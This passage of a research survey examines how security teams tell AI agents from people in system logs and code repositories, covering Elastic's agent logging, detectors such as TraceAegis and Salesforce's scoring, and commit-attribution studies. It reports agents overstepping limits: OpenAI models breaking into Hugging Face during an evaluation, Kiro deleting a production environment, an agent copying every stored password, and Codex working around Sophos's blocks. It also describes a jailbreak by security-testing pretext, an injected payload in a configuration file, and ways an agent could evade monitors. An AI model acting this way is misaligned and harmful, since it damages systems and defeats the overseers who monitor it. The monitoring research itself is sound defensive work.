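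Conventions for the agent's own log are more developed. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for the data that programs produce about their own operation, defines fields for an agent's name and identifier, the conversation, and each tool call. Such conventions make logs from different agents easier to compare, but only if the agents' software produces the data.

### Elastic's log of 13 million events

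Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes a company-scale log of agent activity. Elastic, which sells search and security software, had given hundreds of its developers the coding agent in Cursor, a code editor. Elastic's security software could not distinguish the agent's commands from the developers' because both ran under the developers' accounts.

Cursor can run an outside program at set points in the agent's work, called hooks. Elastic wrote a script of about 280 lines for 13 of these hooks. Before the agent runs a command, Cursor pauses and sends the script a description of the command. The script immediately returns "allow", so that a logging fault cannot hold up the developer, and then writes a line to a log file on the machine. Other software sends the line to a central database. Elastic's sample entry contains the developer's name and email address, the machine, agent, model,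 session, tool and exact command, "npm test -- --watch=false". An analyst can use such entries to separate the agent's commands from the developer's.

In the two months after the May rollout, Elastic collected over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users. That is roughly 240 events per user per day, although one command can produce several events. File reads outnumbered shell commands by about four to one, which surprised the team. The agents also used more than 300 Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, which connect agents to outside tools and data through a common standard. Of those servers, 86% had only one or two users each.

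The log has gaps. Cursor reads its hook settings only when it starts, so at first Elastic's deployment tools showed success everywhere but no events arrived, and the team had to prompt people to restart Cursor. Developers with administrator rights can change the script or remove the settings. Machines that receive their settings through Elastic's Cursor account send no events when a developer logs in to Cursor with a personal account. Elastic watches for machines that remain active but stop sending events. Even so, the absence of a hook event doesn't prove that the developer typed a command.

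Elastic also chose not to record prompts, model responses or file contents, and restricted access to the log because the entries reveal how individual engineers work. This made the log easier for staff to accept. But the log leaves out some information that Ezell and colleagues consider useful for explaining why an agent did something harmful.

### Why behaviour cannot simply replace the record

If the log lacks the agent's name, a detector could try to infer it from behaviour. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, explain why this can fail, using agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. They divide what a detector can observe about a running program p into two parts:

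x(p) = (β(p), ι(p)).

The behaviour of a program p, β(p), includes which other programs it starts and the number, timing and size of its network connections. Its identity, ι(p), includes the names of products, publishers and remote services. Two programs a and b are behavioural twins if β(a) = β(b) but ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

Now take any detector f that uses only behaviour. Since f receives the same input for both twins, it must give the same answer:

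f(β(a)) = f(β(b)).

If an agent and another program look identical in the data a detector uses, the detector either misses the agent or wrongly flags the other program. For example, an agent might contact a language model every five seconds and run a command each time, while the other program is the same script contacting a public index of software packages instead. More training data wouldn't help, because the two programs differ only in information that the detector doesn't use.

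Canale and Soulis call the result trivial. The harder question is how often twins occur in practice, and they argue that close matches are common on developers' computers, where ordinary installation tools also download files and run commands. They concede that a detector with richer features might do better. For instance, a language model's answer arrives over the network in a recognisable stream of small pieces, and an agent may run its next command just after the stream ends. The argument doesn't rule out using these aspects of behaviour.

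The argument compares agents with other software, but it also applies to agents and people. The less a log records, the more often a person and an agent will look identical in it. An hour of mouse movements and keystrokes would probably distinguish the engineer from her agent, but a single database entry with a time, a username and a corrected address probably would not.

### Testing behaviour against identity

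To test the argument, Canale and Soulis built 12 synthetic agents, three AI components that were not complete agents, and nine harmless workloads. Most of the agents were short scripts that kept a connection to a real AI service, using an invalid key, and regularly ran a harmless command. Three of the harmless workloads ran the same scripts but contacted services unrelated to AI. Five were common developer tasks such as installing packages. The last tested a setting that had caused a false alarm in an earlier version of the detector.

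The researchers compared two behavioural rules with their own tool, Agent Detector. The narrower rule flags any script interpreter that has an encrypted web connection and has started a command shell. The broader rule applies the same test to any program. Agent Detector first looks for evidence that a program uses a language model, mainly by checking its connections against a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It then checks whether the program runs commands.

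Each test ran five times on one laptop with ordinary user rights, and an agent counted as detected if a method flagged it in most of those runs.

| Method | Agents detected (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower behavioural rule | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Broader behavioural rule | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and a package installation, while Agent Detector flagged none of them. Agent Detector found all three AI components, whereas each behavioural rule found one.

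The perfect score overstates how reliable Agent Detector is. The tool caught two of the agents in only three of the five runs, and in another five runs with administrator rights it missed one agent every time. The researchers had also corrected it after seeing it fail on five of the test cases. The test had so few cases that the 95% confidence intervals for precision overlap, at 0.74 to 1.00 for Agent Detector and 0.42 to 0.92 for the broader rule. Precision also depends on how many twins the researchers chose to include. Canale and Soulis say the test is too small to rank the methods. It does clearly show that simple behavioural rules cannot separate twins.

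Agent Detector can fail to identify agents or the services they use. Many AI services share network addresses with unrelated websites, so it needs the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up names to tell which service a program is using. Those records expired after one to five minutes, but connections often lasted longer. Over six minutes, the tool identified the service in 168 of 288 scans. It normally scans only once an hour, and in a separate test, 15 of 40 randomly timed scans detected an agent that connected only occasionally. The tool also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a virtual machine and one that reached its model through a service missing from the catalogue.

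Even a successful scan can show only that an agent is running under the engineer's account. Unlike a delegation record, it can't show which of that account's file reads the agent made.

### Bots posing as agents, and agents posing as people

On public websites, visitors often identify themselves only by a name that their software sends, and other software can send the same name. Pogorelec (2026), in *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans*, reports a case from the security vendor Cequence. In one week in October, an online marketplace received 414,210 visits under the name of a popular AI agent. All were failed sign-in attempts by attackers testing stolen passwords in bulk. They outnumbered the genuine agent visits that Cequence counted across five industries that week by about three to two. If the marketplace had used the name to label visits as agent activity, its agent baseline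 would have consisted largely of attacks.

In the opposite case, a telecom company noticed a new stream of automated visits in September, a day after a large consumer platform launched a personal agent. The visits appeared to come from an ordinary desktop browser. Within three weeks, they grew from about 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in to customers' accounts, completed the extra security check, looked at bills and put devices in shopping carts. Cequence judged more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions to be automated but harmless, and the traffic was allowed to continue under monitoring.

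A browser update exposed this agent. The telecom company's customers took about two weeks to move to the new version, while the share of the agent's traffic using it rose from almost none to about 98% in 48 hours. This supports Canale and Soulis's concession that timing can reveal agents. But the evidence came from thousands of visits, and a single visit might not have stood out.

Agents seem to rarely identify themselves honestly. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites the security vendor Arkose Labs, which found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it considered legitimate carried no verified information about what the agent was or whom it represented. Arkose and Cequence both sell tools for managing such traffic, and their figures depend on their own methods for deciding what counts as an agent. If the figures are even roughly right, a website that treats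 every visitor without an agent label as human will include many agents in its human baseline.

### What a name in the log proves

A successful login proves that the person or program that signed in had valid credentials. As the telecom case shows, it does not prove that a person was present, even when the login included an extra security check. It also does not prove that the same person or program did everything that followed. For example, the engineer may sign in herself at nine and leave her agent working in the same session until midnight.

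A delegation token proves more, as long as the directory and its signing keys are secure. It shows that the directory allowed a particular agent to act for a particular person, with certain permissions and for a limited time. Even with a valid token, the person may not have wanted every action, and the agent may have been following instructions from a malicious web page instead of hers.

An agent label backed by the agent's own credential is more reliable than a human label. It is fairly good evidence that an agent acted, because people have little reason to use an agent's account, although someone who stole the credential could. A human label often means only that nobody registered an agent. Sorting records by login will therefore tend to produce a fairly clean agent baseline and a human baseline with an unknown share of agent records, and in the earlier file-read example a 5% share was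 already too much.

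## Detecting misuse in logs with separate human and agent baselines

A company that has labelled its logs correctly can build one baseline from its employees' records and another from its agents'. The human baseline mainly helps to show that software is operating an account. An agent's own baseline can show that the agent has started to behave differently, which is a better sign that something is wrong.

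### What each baseline can reveal

People sleep, need a few seconds to read one page before they open the next, and usually open only a small part of what their accounts can access. A human baseline would therefore flag an employee's account for running 40 commands a minute, being active through the night and reading every folder on the finance drive.

An analyst still can't tell from the alert whether the activity is harmful. Fishbein notes that suspicious activity the user didn't know about used to be a strong sign that an attacker had taken over the machine. Analysts now first have to find out whether the user's own agent was responsible.

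On an agent baseline, speed and night work are normal, so other changes matter more. For example, an agent that pays invoices might always look up the supplier, read the contract and then record the payment. It would be unusual for that agent to send an email for the first time, or to record a payment before reading the contract. A human baseline would probably flag neither, because people send emails all day and do their tasks in many different orders. The agent might also read the bank details of every supplier instead of one. A machine learning engineer interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* gave the example of an agent that saves less of its work but runs code continuously, which a company could see in its internal logs.

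Agents' own logs also contain fields that people's records lack. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and describes logs that record the inputs and results of each tool call, the agent's stated plans, its permissions and the amount of text its model processed. Nobody can pool these fields with human records, so the choice between pooled and separate baselines matters only for the logs that people and agents share, such as sign-ins and file reads.

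### Old rules and ordinary coding agents

Many older detection rules have a built-in human baseline, because the people who wrote them assumed that only attackers would do certain things on an office computer. Sophos describes a rule, more than five years old, that flags commands in PowerShell, the Windows scripting language, if they format text in a way that attackers used as a mild disguise. Coding agents now format their commands similarly, so the rule flags those too.

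AI-related alerts made up only 0.43% of the about 16.9 million alerts in Intezer's data, according to Fishbein's report of August 2026, but their monthly number rose by 685%, or nearly eightfold, between February and June. The report's conclusion gives a larger figure, an 18-fold rise in six months, probably because that period includes a month when some regions were not yet reporting steadily. Intezer's software closed 81.7% of the AI-related alerts automatically and sent 5.4% to a human analyst. For the noisiest detections, between 77% and 99% of the alerts were harmless.

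The few real attacks in the report were mostly phishing emails that used AI companies' names as bait. The report describes no confirmed attack by a customer's own agent, so its data can't show how many misbehaving agents a new baseline would catch.

The data include conduct that a company may never want to accept as normal. To get a single access token, one agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file. This supports Sophos's case for keeping some fixed rules, because such conduct will eventually count as normal in an agent baseline if it happens often enough.

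### TraceAegis, a baseline built from tool calls

In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a detector that learns one agent's normal behaviour from its past tool calls. A gateway between the agent and its tools records what the agent sends to each tool, what the tool returns, and the order of the calls. The detector doesn't need the agent's prompts or reasoning, which companies that buy agents often can't obtain.

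One of the paper's examples is an agent that tells patients which clinic departments to visit. It calls two tools, A1 and A2, to analyse the patient's description, then one tool for each department it recommends. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, it might call A1, A2, orthopaedics and then psychiatry, or call psychiatry before orthopaedics. A detector that memorised whole sequences could flag the less common order as an anomaly.

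TraceAegis avoids this by giving every tool a level. If two tools appear in both orders in past traces, it puts them on the same level and ignores their order. A1 and A2 always come earlier, so they get higher levels, and their order matters. It then splits each trace into small units, here A1 → A2 → orthopaedics and A1 → A2 → psychiatry.

Next, a language model writes rules about the content of these units. If the agent sent past patients with knee pain and arm pain to orthopaedics, the rule allows either symptom to lead there. A new trace P has to pass both checks:

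Normal(P) = Struc(P) ∧ Sem(P).

Struc(P) is true if every unit in the trace has appeared before, Sem(P) is true if the content follows the rules, and ∧ means "and". A trace that calls orthopaedics before A1 fails the structure check. A trace that sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department passes the structure check but fails the content check.

Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the clinic agent and on an agent that handles purchase requests for a simulated carmaker. For each agent they generated 1,300 normal traces and 300 abnormal ones. Half the abnormal traces used a sequence that had never occurred, and half used a familiar sequence with the wrong content. They compared TraceAegis with the same language models judging traces without it. The published scores imply that each test used 300 normal and 300 abnormal traces, so the number of false alarms can be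 calculated.

| Agent and language model | Recall, model alone | Recall with TraceAegis | False alarms, model alone (of 300) | False alarms with TraceAegis (of 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, GPT-OSS-120B | 78% | 97% | 6 | 23 |
| Clinic, DeepSeek-V3 | 78% | 96% | 15 | 10 |
| Purchasing, GPT-OSS-120B | 49% | 93% | 7 | 18 |
| Purchasing, DeepSeek-V3 | 76% | 93% | 12 | 21 |

Recall rose in all four rows, but false alarms rose in three of them. Even the best result, 10 false alarms in 300 normal traces, would be a problem in practice. At that rate, an agent that handles 1,000 requests a day would cause about 33 false alarms daily. TraceAegis outputs only a yes or no for each trace, so analysts can't review the most suspicious ones first.

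Most of the benefit came from the levels. Removing them lowered the F1 score on GPT-OSS-120B from 0.95 to 0.50, while removing the content rules lowered it only to 0.89.

The researchers also tested TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for security flaws in software. Testers planted 140 anomalies in the agent's sequences, and TraceAegis found 132, a recall of 94.3%. The paper reports this figure as accuracy, but it counts only planted anomalies. In one case, a hidden payload in a public configuration file made the agent write its report before it had run its checks.

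TraceAegis could be particularly vulnerable to contamination. New traces can add to the relations between tools it has learned but can't remove any, so an undetected attack in the history could make its own sequence acceptable from then on. The agents in the tests also follow fairly fixed workflows, whereas a coding agent that improvises, as Codex did when Sophos's software blocked its downloads, would keep producing new sequences.

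### Scoring the user, the agent and the organisation

Gateway logs don't record the person who gave the agent its task. In *1.8M Prompts, 30 Alerts*, Rittinghouse and Huang (2026) presented a method that includes that person. Both are security data scientists at Salesforce, whose customers build their own agents on its Agentforce platform. According to an outside website's notes on the transcript, the scale was 55,000 organisations, more than 12,000 active agents a day and about 1.8 million prompts a day.

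The detector measures how far each session departs from what is normal for the user, the agent and the organisation, then combines the results. For example, a sales manager might ask an agent for every customer's phone number. The request may be ordinary for the manager, who often exports lists, but very unusual for an agent that normally opens one record at a time. The detector measures how often a session queries the database, what share of the data it reads and how rarely agents access the requested fields. It also checks whether those fields contain personal data. Salesforce can't inspect the prompts because they belong to its customers.

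According to the notes, scoring each agent within its organisation produced far fewer false alarms than scoring users alone, because agents behave more predictably than people. This is close to the claim that separate baselines improve detection, but the notes contain no figures for it.

The team abandoned a score for how complicated a database query was because the agents write the queries, so the score mostly reflected how each agent was designed. The team had expected attackers to need complicated queries to steal data, an assumption about people that can fail for agents.

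The system raises fewer than 30 alerts a day. That count is little evidence of accuracy, because a high enough threshold would keep any system below 30, and the team was still working on grading its past alerts. Combining three levels can reduce false alarms in principle. If each level wrongly flagged 1% of normal prompts and the errors were independent, all three would flag about one normal prompt in a million, or roughly two a day at Salesforce's volume. But the levels all score the same activity, so a harmless new project could look unusual on all three at once.

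*When AI Agents Go Rogue* (Huang, 2026) describes a related trial that computed more than 30 features from system logs and grouped similar agents to find outliers. The summary mentions differences between agent and human user profiles, again without figures, and lists gaps in the logs among the difficulties.

### Agents with no history

Salesforce expects a new agent to trigger many false alarms in about its first 14 days. Many agents don't last that long. A developer might start one to fix a single bug, and it may stop running after ten minutes and 30 log entries.

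The Wells Fargo method's weighting for new employees helps only a little here, because the agent would usually disappear while its score still depended mostly on its group. A detector therefore needs to attach the history to something that outlasts the agent, such as the template it came from or the task it repeats. Canale's simulated company does this for ordinary software. Programs there run as tasks within jobs, and the detectors learn what is normal for each job, so a new task can be compared with its job's history.

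This works best if agents from the same template do similar work. Two copies of a general-purpose assistant may have little in common if one summarises emails and the other reorganises a file server. A baseline wide enough for both will hide unusual behaviour in either, as a pooled baseline does. Some agents may have no useful comparison group. *Signals in the Noise* reports one interviewee's concern that agents increasingly write custom infrastructure for each deployment, which leaves nothing in common to look for.

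An intruder can also exploit the warm-up period. To keep analysts from losing trust in the system, Salesforce's team recommends warning them that alerts about new agents are often false. An attacker who starts a new agent for each step would benefit from that warning every time.

### How steady automation becomes normal

A long history can be a problem too. Suppose an employee signs in 8 times a day on average, with a standard deviation of 3, and the detector's baseline covers the last 14 days. The employee sets up an agent that signs in every half hour, so the account records 48 sign-ins a day. On the first day, the account scores (48 − 8) / 3 = 13.3. An analyst investigates, finds a harmless agent and adds that day's data to the baseline.

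That day raises both the average and the standard deviation, so the second day scores only 3.5. The third scores 2.4, below the usual threshold of 3. After two weeks the baseline consists entirely of days with 48 sign-ins, and an intruder who signed in at the same rate would look normal. If the agent stopped and the employee went back to 8 sign-ins a day, the drop would look like an anomaly.

However, no person signs in every half hour for two weeks without sleeping. A check for the longest pause in each day would still flag the account, because human limits stay the same when the baseline changes. But the check would show only that software is signing in, which the analyst already knows in this case.

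*From Noise to Signal*, an August 2026 study by Christopher Henshaw and Gour Karmakar, tested whether language models could apply this kind of judgement. The researchers ran a small network of virtual machines on one laptop, with one machine attacking another. They condensed hundreds of login events into 75 scenarios and labelled 24 normal and 51 anomalous. They compared the language models with Wazuh, which applies fixed rules, and with the anomaly detector in OpenSearch, which learns from past activity.

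| Method | Anomalies missed (of 51) | Borderline anomalies missed (of 20) | Normal scenarios flagged (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6 (11.8%) | 4 | 2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 16 (31.4%) | 9 | 1 |
| Wazuh rules | 35 (68.6%) | 16 | 1 |
| OpenSearch detector | 38 (74.5%) | 17 | 0 |

A third model, GPT-OSS 20B, gave answers in the required format for only 22 scenarios, but 21 of those answers were right.

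The gap between the language models and OpenSearch is large, but the two didn't receive the same information. Each model read a written description of a scenario, such as several failed logins followed by a successful one from the same address. Its instructions also listed seven cues, including no night-time breaks, very regular timing and actions too fast for a person. The researchers had already picked out the relevant pattern for the models, while OpenSearch had to find it in numbers computed from the log. The paper acknowledges that the experiment doesn't prove that the models' reasoning alone caused the improvement.

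The researchers labelled a scenario anomalous if it strongly suggested "automation or misuse", so a harmless agent that looked automated could count as an anomaly. A high score on this test therefore partly measures how well a model recognises software rather than misuse.

The test is also too small to measure false alarms well. Two wrong flags among 24 normal scenarios is a rate of 8.3%, which would produce more alerts than analysts in a large company could handle. Even OpenSearch's perfect result is compatible with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 12%. The models were small and from 2024 and 2025, though, so current models might do better.

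### The missing comparison

None of these studies scores the same logs both with people and agents pooled and with them separated, and such a comparison may not exist yet. TraceAegis uses only agent records, and the authentication study covers one monitored computer and no AI agents.

Canale offers indirect evidence that narrower baselines can help, although its gains did not come from separating human and agent records. Its detectors already had baselines for each person, device, service and job, but they missed large data thefts that left traces in only one log. Adding a baseline for each combination of account, database table and hour caught 29 of 39 such thefts.

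Canale also found that baselines work better if the detector connects them. In the simulation, an alert about one account added some suspicion to the accounts, devices and programs that appeared with it in the logs. With the same signals and a limit of ten false alarms a day, recall rose from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several systems. For agents, this suggests that a company that separates an agent's records from its owner's should still link them, because an odd request by the owner and an odd query by the agent may each be too weak to raise an alert alone.

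The same simulation could provide the missing test, since it already contains both people and automated services. Researchers could add AI agents, merge the baselines, and run the same attacks again. The result might overstate the benefit of separate baselines. Activity levels vary far less among Canale's simulated people than among people in real data, so a human baseline built from them would be unrealistically narrow. A version with more varied people exists and would make the test fairer.

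### Three incidents as tests

Real incidents can't replace such an experiment, but they show where each baseline would have applied.

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. By Anthropic's account, the agent did 80% to 90% of the work, often making several requests a second, and the attackers got it to take part by describing the work as legitimate security testing. At the targeted organisations, a human baseline could have flagged a stolen employee account for its speed and breadth of access. Baselines for the organisations' own agents would have helped little, because the attacking agent wasn't one of them. Anthropic discovered the campaign after noticing suspicious activity on its own service. Detecting it there with a baseline for coding agents might have been difficult,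 because many customers run such agents at high speed and some do real security testing.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face began with a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the company's data-processing software, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The agent then gained wider permissions, moved through internal systems and carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend. Hugging Face says that the intruder reached several credentials belonging to its services. A baseline of human activity would have been little help, at least at first, because the intrusion started in an automated process. A baseline for that process looks more promising, because software that prepares datasets should rarely need to search for credentials. Hugging Face's anomaly detection caught the intrusion, and the company says it detected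 and analysed the attack largely with its own AI.

OpenAI's side of the incident is less clear-cut because its models were taking part in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, where attempts to exploit software are probably normal. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* reports that the models broke into Hugging Face while looking for a solution to the problem they had been set, and that OpenAI's security team discovered their anomalous activity. An agent baseline would have had to detect the new target rather than the exploit attempts. In its technical report, OpenAI concludes in hindsight that guardrails it uses in production would have detected the conduct as unsafe.

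The third incident is an outage at AWS in December 2025. *Signals in the Noise*, relying on a report in The Guardian, says that Amazon's coding agent Kiro received a routine task and decided to delete and rebuild an entire production environment. The outage lasted 13 hours, and no standard security alarm went off. Amazon blamed the outage on access permissions that its staff had set up wrongly, not on AI.

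If the agent had never deleted an environment before, its own baseline would have flagged the command. A human baseline might have too, since engineers don't often delete production systems either. But an alert would have come too late unless the detector could block the command before it ran. Salesforce's system, for example, takes 12 to 24 hours to detect an anomaly. Requiring a person to approve such deletions would have protected AWS better than either baseline.

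### Experts who doubt the approach

*Signals in the Noise* appeared about three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. It draws on 14 interviews, but the strongest doubts about separating agents from people come from two chapters, one based on four of those interviews and the other on three, so these doubts are the views of a few people.

A software engineer who has built AI products called it "futile" to look for technical differences between agents and people, because both increasingly use the same devices, browsers and connections. The engineer would treat agents like human users and ask whether their output is bad. This is a serious objection where agents work inside employees' accounts. It is weaker where agents have their own accounts and logs, because the company can identify them from its records and doesn't need to infer it from behaviour. Treating agents like people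 can also cause false alarms, as it did in Fishbein's data.

Another interviewee, an AI security engineer, said of years of attempts to detect abnormal server and browser behaviour automatically, "we never really succeeded at that." An AI safety researcher in the same study still preferred anomaly detection for new kinds of threat, and both can be right. Salesforce's experience suggests that anomalies may also be easier to detect in an agent that does one narrow job than in a server or a person, but this may not be true of a general-purpose agent.

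All three experts interviewed about behaviour doubted that timing reliably distinguishes agents from humans. One recalled that defenders used to look for suspiciously regular intervals, until attackers began to randomise their delays. A second expected a rogue AI to operate during office hours. The third thought that an agent without a deadline might work at a human pace without intending to deceive.

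However, an intruder that slows down gives the company more time to find it. If the agent at Hugging Face had limited itself to one action a minute for eight hours a day, 20,000 actions would have taken it about 42 working days instead of a weekend. Most agents have no reason to disguise their timing, so timing could still help a company remove their records from its human baseline, even if it fails against a careful attacker.

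The same three experts considered what an AI system produces to be more reliable evidence. They suggested that a human attacker might disguise one function in a program, while an AI might disguise the whole program because the extra work takes it no effort. They would also look for great skill used for a small goal. The Hugging Face intrusion fits that description fairly well, since OpenAI's models broke into another company to solve an evaluation problem.

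Detecting that an agent has done too much, though, requires knowing what it was asked to do. Salesforce can't read its customers' prompts, and Elastic chose not to record its developers' prompts. Security teams also lack the cases needed to test any of these signs. One interviewee said that security teams don't currently record whether an attack involved AI, because they can stop it without knowing.

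## Telling agent code from human code

Code repositories keep every change along with its author's name and often a credit to the AI tool used, so agents' work may be easier to separate from people's there than in system logs. But the credits are optional, and without them a detector can rank commits by how likely it is that an agent wrote them but can't reliably label each one.

### How agents mark their work

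Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a crash in a photo app. The agent edits two files and saves the changed lines, called the diff, as a commit. The developer then opens a pull request, a proposal to merge one or more commits into the project's main version. The pull request has a title and description, and other developers can comment on it before a maintainer accepts or rejects it. Many maintainers "squash" a pull request when they accept it, which combines its commits into one.

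Some agents commit from their own accounts. GitHub Copilot's agent uses "Copilot", and Cursor's uses "cursoragent". Claude Code instead commits under the developer's account and ends the commit message with the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude", called a trailer. The trailer is plain text, so anyone can add or delete it.

Users can change or remove many of these marks. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code lets users replace its trailer with any text, and that Cursor lets users and administrators switch its trailer off. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code's default for crediting Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases, so a sudden drop in Copilot credits could mean only that developers had installed an update.

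Other marks lead back to the agent's session. *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) describes pull requests by the agent Devin that link to the run that produced the change. An investigator may learn much more from such a link than from a name, but the link covers the whole pull request. It would be more exact for the agent's software to record which lines it wrote, but that record would have to stay attached when somebody moved or rewrote them. Agents' code often changes. In an earlier study cited by Horikawa and colleagues, 45.1% of merged Claude Code pull requests underwent further changes, such as bug fixes. If a maintainer squashes the agent's commits together with a person's corrections, one label covers both.

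### The Linux kernel's disclosure rule

The Linux kernel project accepted AI-assisted code in 2026 but asked developers to disclose it. *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (It's FOSS, 2026) traces the rule to a 2025 meeting of kernel maintainers, who agreed that a human must answer for every patch and that developers should disclose the tools they use. Under the written rule, which came with Linux 7.0, developers should add a commit trailer such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus", which names the agent and the model.

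By July, some developers wanted to drop the tag. In a proposal quoted by Laurent Pinchart (2026) on the kernel mailing list, Jeff Layton argued that not everyone followed the rule, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear what the information was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, objected in the same discussion that the tag was already useful for many patches he handled.

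Kernel developers first tried a compromise. In *coding-assistants*, Corbet (2026) posted a patch by Christian Brauner that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM", which discloses the use of a language model without naming the model. Corbet mentioned that at least one maintainer was removing the tags before applying patches. The shorter tag entered the kernel's documentation only temporarily.

Use of the tag was low but growing. One participant in the July discussion counted 706 commits with the tag in the first test release of Linux 7.2, or about 5% of the total. The share was about 10% of 18,533 commits for Linux 7.3, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026). Developers believed actual AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the tag out on purpose. In October Sasha Levin,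 who had pushed for a written policy in 2025, proposed removing the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now agreed.

The current version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, no longer calls for the tag. It still forbids agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The human who adds the line takes full responsibility for the change.

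Maintainers still want to know how a patch was made. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post critical of the change, quotes the Linux news site LWN as reporting that developers should put this information in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. Reviewers will see it there, but someone who later builds a baseline from the commits normally won't, because commits don't include the cover letter.

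### Why an unmarked commit proves little

A contributor has a reason to hide AI help if disclosure brings closer scrutiny. Another participant in the July discussion argued that the kernel's rule was unenforceable and penalised the people who followed it, since contributors can deny using AI and maintainers can't prove otherwise.

Horikawa and colleagues describe a dispute over whether AI wrote a pull request. The maintainer of an open-source media player closed the request, which changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines, as probably AI-generated. None of its commits was marked as an agent's, and the contributor said he or she had used AI only to autocomplete code. More than 240 users endorsed the maintainer's comment, but that doesn't establish who wrote the code. A dataset that treats unmarked commits as human would count these as human.

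Marks can also be missing when nobody is hiding anything. A credit in a pull request's description may not appear in its commits. Horikawa and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI's Codex because the account names and trailers they relied on didn't identify its commits. This is a large gap, because Codex wrote about 65% of the agent pull requests that Ghaleb studied.

Ghaleb measured some of this contamination in AIDev, a public dataset of GitHub pull requests. Of 6,618 pull requests labelled human, 334 (5.0%) contained an explicit sign of AI help, such as a credit to a named tool. In the earlier file-read example, 5% contamination was enough to hide the unusual session. Counting every co-author or sign-off line as a sign of AI help would have inflated the estimate roughly threefold, because people also use those lines to credit each other.

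The real share is probably higher. Ghaleb trained a model to tell agents' pull requests from people's after removing all known marks, then used it to score the pull requests labeled human. It rated 10.5% of them as more likely to be an agent's work than a person's. Among the few it scored above 0.9, 39.1% contained an explicit mark that the model had not seen, so its high scores were not random. However, the model's examples of human work came from the same doubtful labels, and Ghaleb treats 10.5% as an upper bound.

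### A test on 7.8 million commits

If marks are missing, a detector might still recognise an agent from the commit itself. Horikawa and colleagues tested this in October 2026 on 7,837,946 commits from 1,226 long-running, active GitHub repositories. The commits came from three 15-month periods. The first ended before GitHub previewed Copilot, the second fell after AI assistants had spread but before the studied agents appeared in AIDev, and the third began once several agents were widely available.

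| Author and period | Commits | Median words in message | Median lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, March 2020 to June 2021 | 2,504,139 | 7 | 16 |
| People, September 2023 to December 2024 | 2,509,950 | 8 | 16 |
| People, June 2025 to August 2026 | 2,654,096 | 9 | 21 |
| Claude Code, June 2025 to August 2026 | 141,034 | 65 | 60 |
| Copilot, June 2025 to August 2026 | 27,179 | 14 | 26 |

Three other agents (Cursor, Devin and Google's Jules) contributed only 1,548 commits in total. The "people" rows cover commits that carried no recognised sign of AI and did not come from a known bot, so they probably include some agent commits.

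The researchers then masked the marks by deleting lines that credited an agent, linked to its website or came from a vendor's template, and by replacing any remaining tool names with a placeholder. They trained detectors on some repositories and tested them on others, so that a detector couldn't succeed by memorising patterns specific to one project.

The best detector on the full test set used the words in the commit message and diff. It gave more weight to words that are rare across commits and learned which ones pointed to an agent. Its ROC AUC was 0.859, which means that a random agent commit had an 85.9% chance of scoring higher than a random human commit. This is the same measure as in the Los Alamos test, where guessing gives 0.5.

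The detector's AUC of 0.859 overstates how useful it is, because AUC ignores the base rate and agent commits made up only 5.9% of the test set. At the threshold the researchers had chosen on separate data, the detector's recall was 0.497 and its precision was 0.332. In 10,000 commits, about 592 would come from agents. The detector would flag 886 commits, of which 294 would be by agents and 592 by people.

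It wrongly flags about 6.3% of human commits. If half of all commits came from agents, the same error rates would give a precision of

0.497 / (0.497 + 0.063) ≈ 0.89.

A stricter threshold doesn't solve the problem. The researchers' main detector, XGBoost, combines many small decision trees and uses 32 measurements of each commit, such as message length and the types of files changed. Among the 1% of commits it scored highest, only 31.6% came from agents, and those were 5.3% of all agent commits.

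A general-purpose language model did about as well as the specialised detectors. On a balanced sample of 4,000 commits, OpenAI's gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples. XGBoost reached 0.783, but the difference is too small to be conclusive. CodeBERT, an older language model trained on code, had the best result on that sample, 0.852, using only commit messages. Its precision would have been 0.169 at the real share of agent commits.

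### Long messages and large changes

Agents are identifiable mostly by how much they write about a change. In a typical repository, Claude Code's median message has 73 words, compared with 10 for people. Removing the message measurements from XGBoost lowered its AUC from 0.792 to 0.645, while removing any other group of measurements barely changed it.

A simpler detector that used only the numbers of message words, changed lines and changed files reached 0.789, almost the same as XGBoost with all 32 measurements. The code contributed little to detection. When limited to the diff, the word-based detector fell from 0.859 to 0.716, and CodeBERT reached only 0.589.

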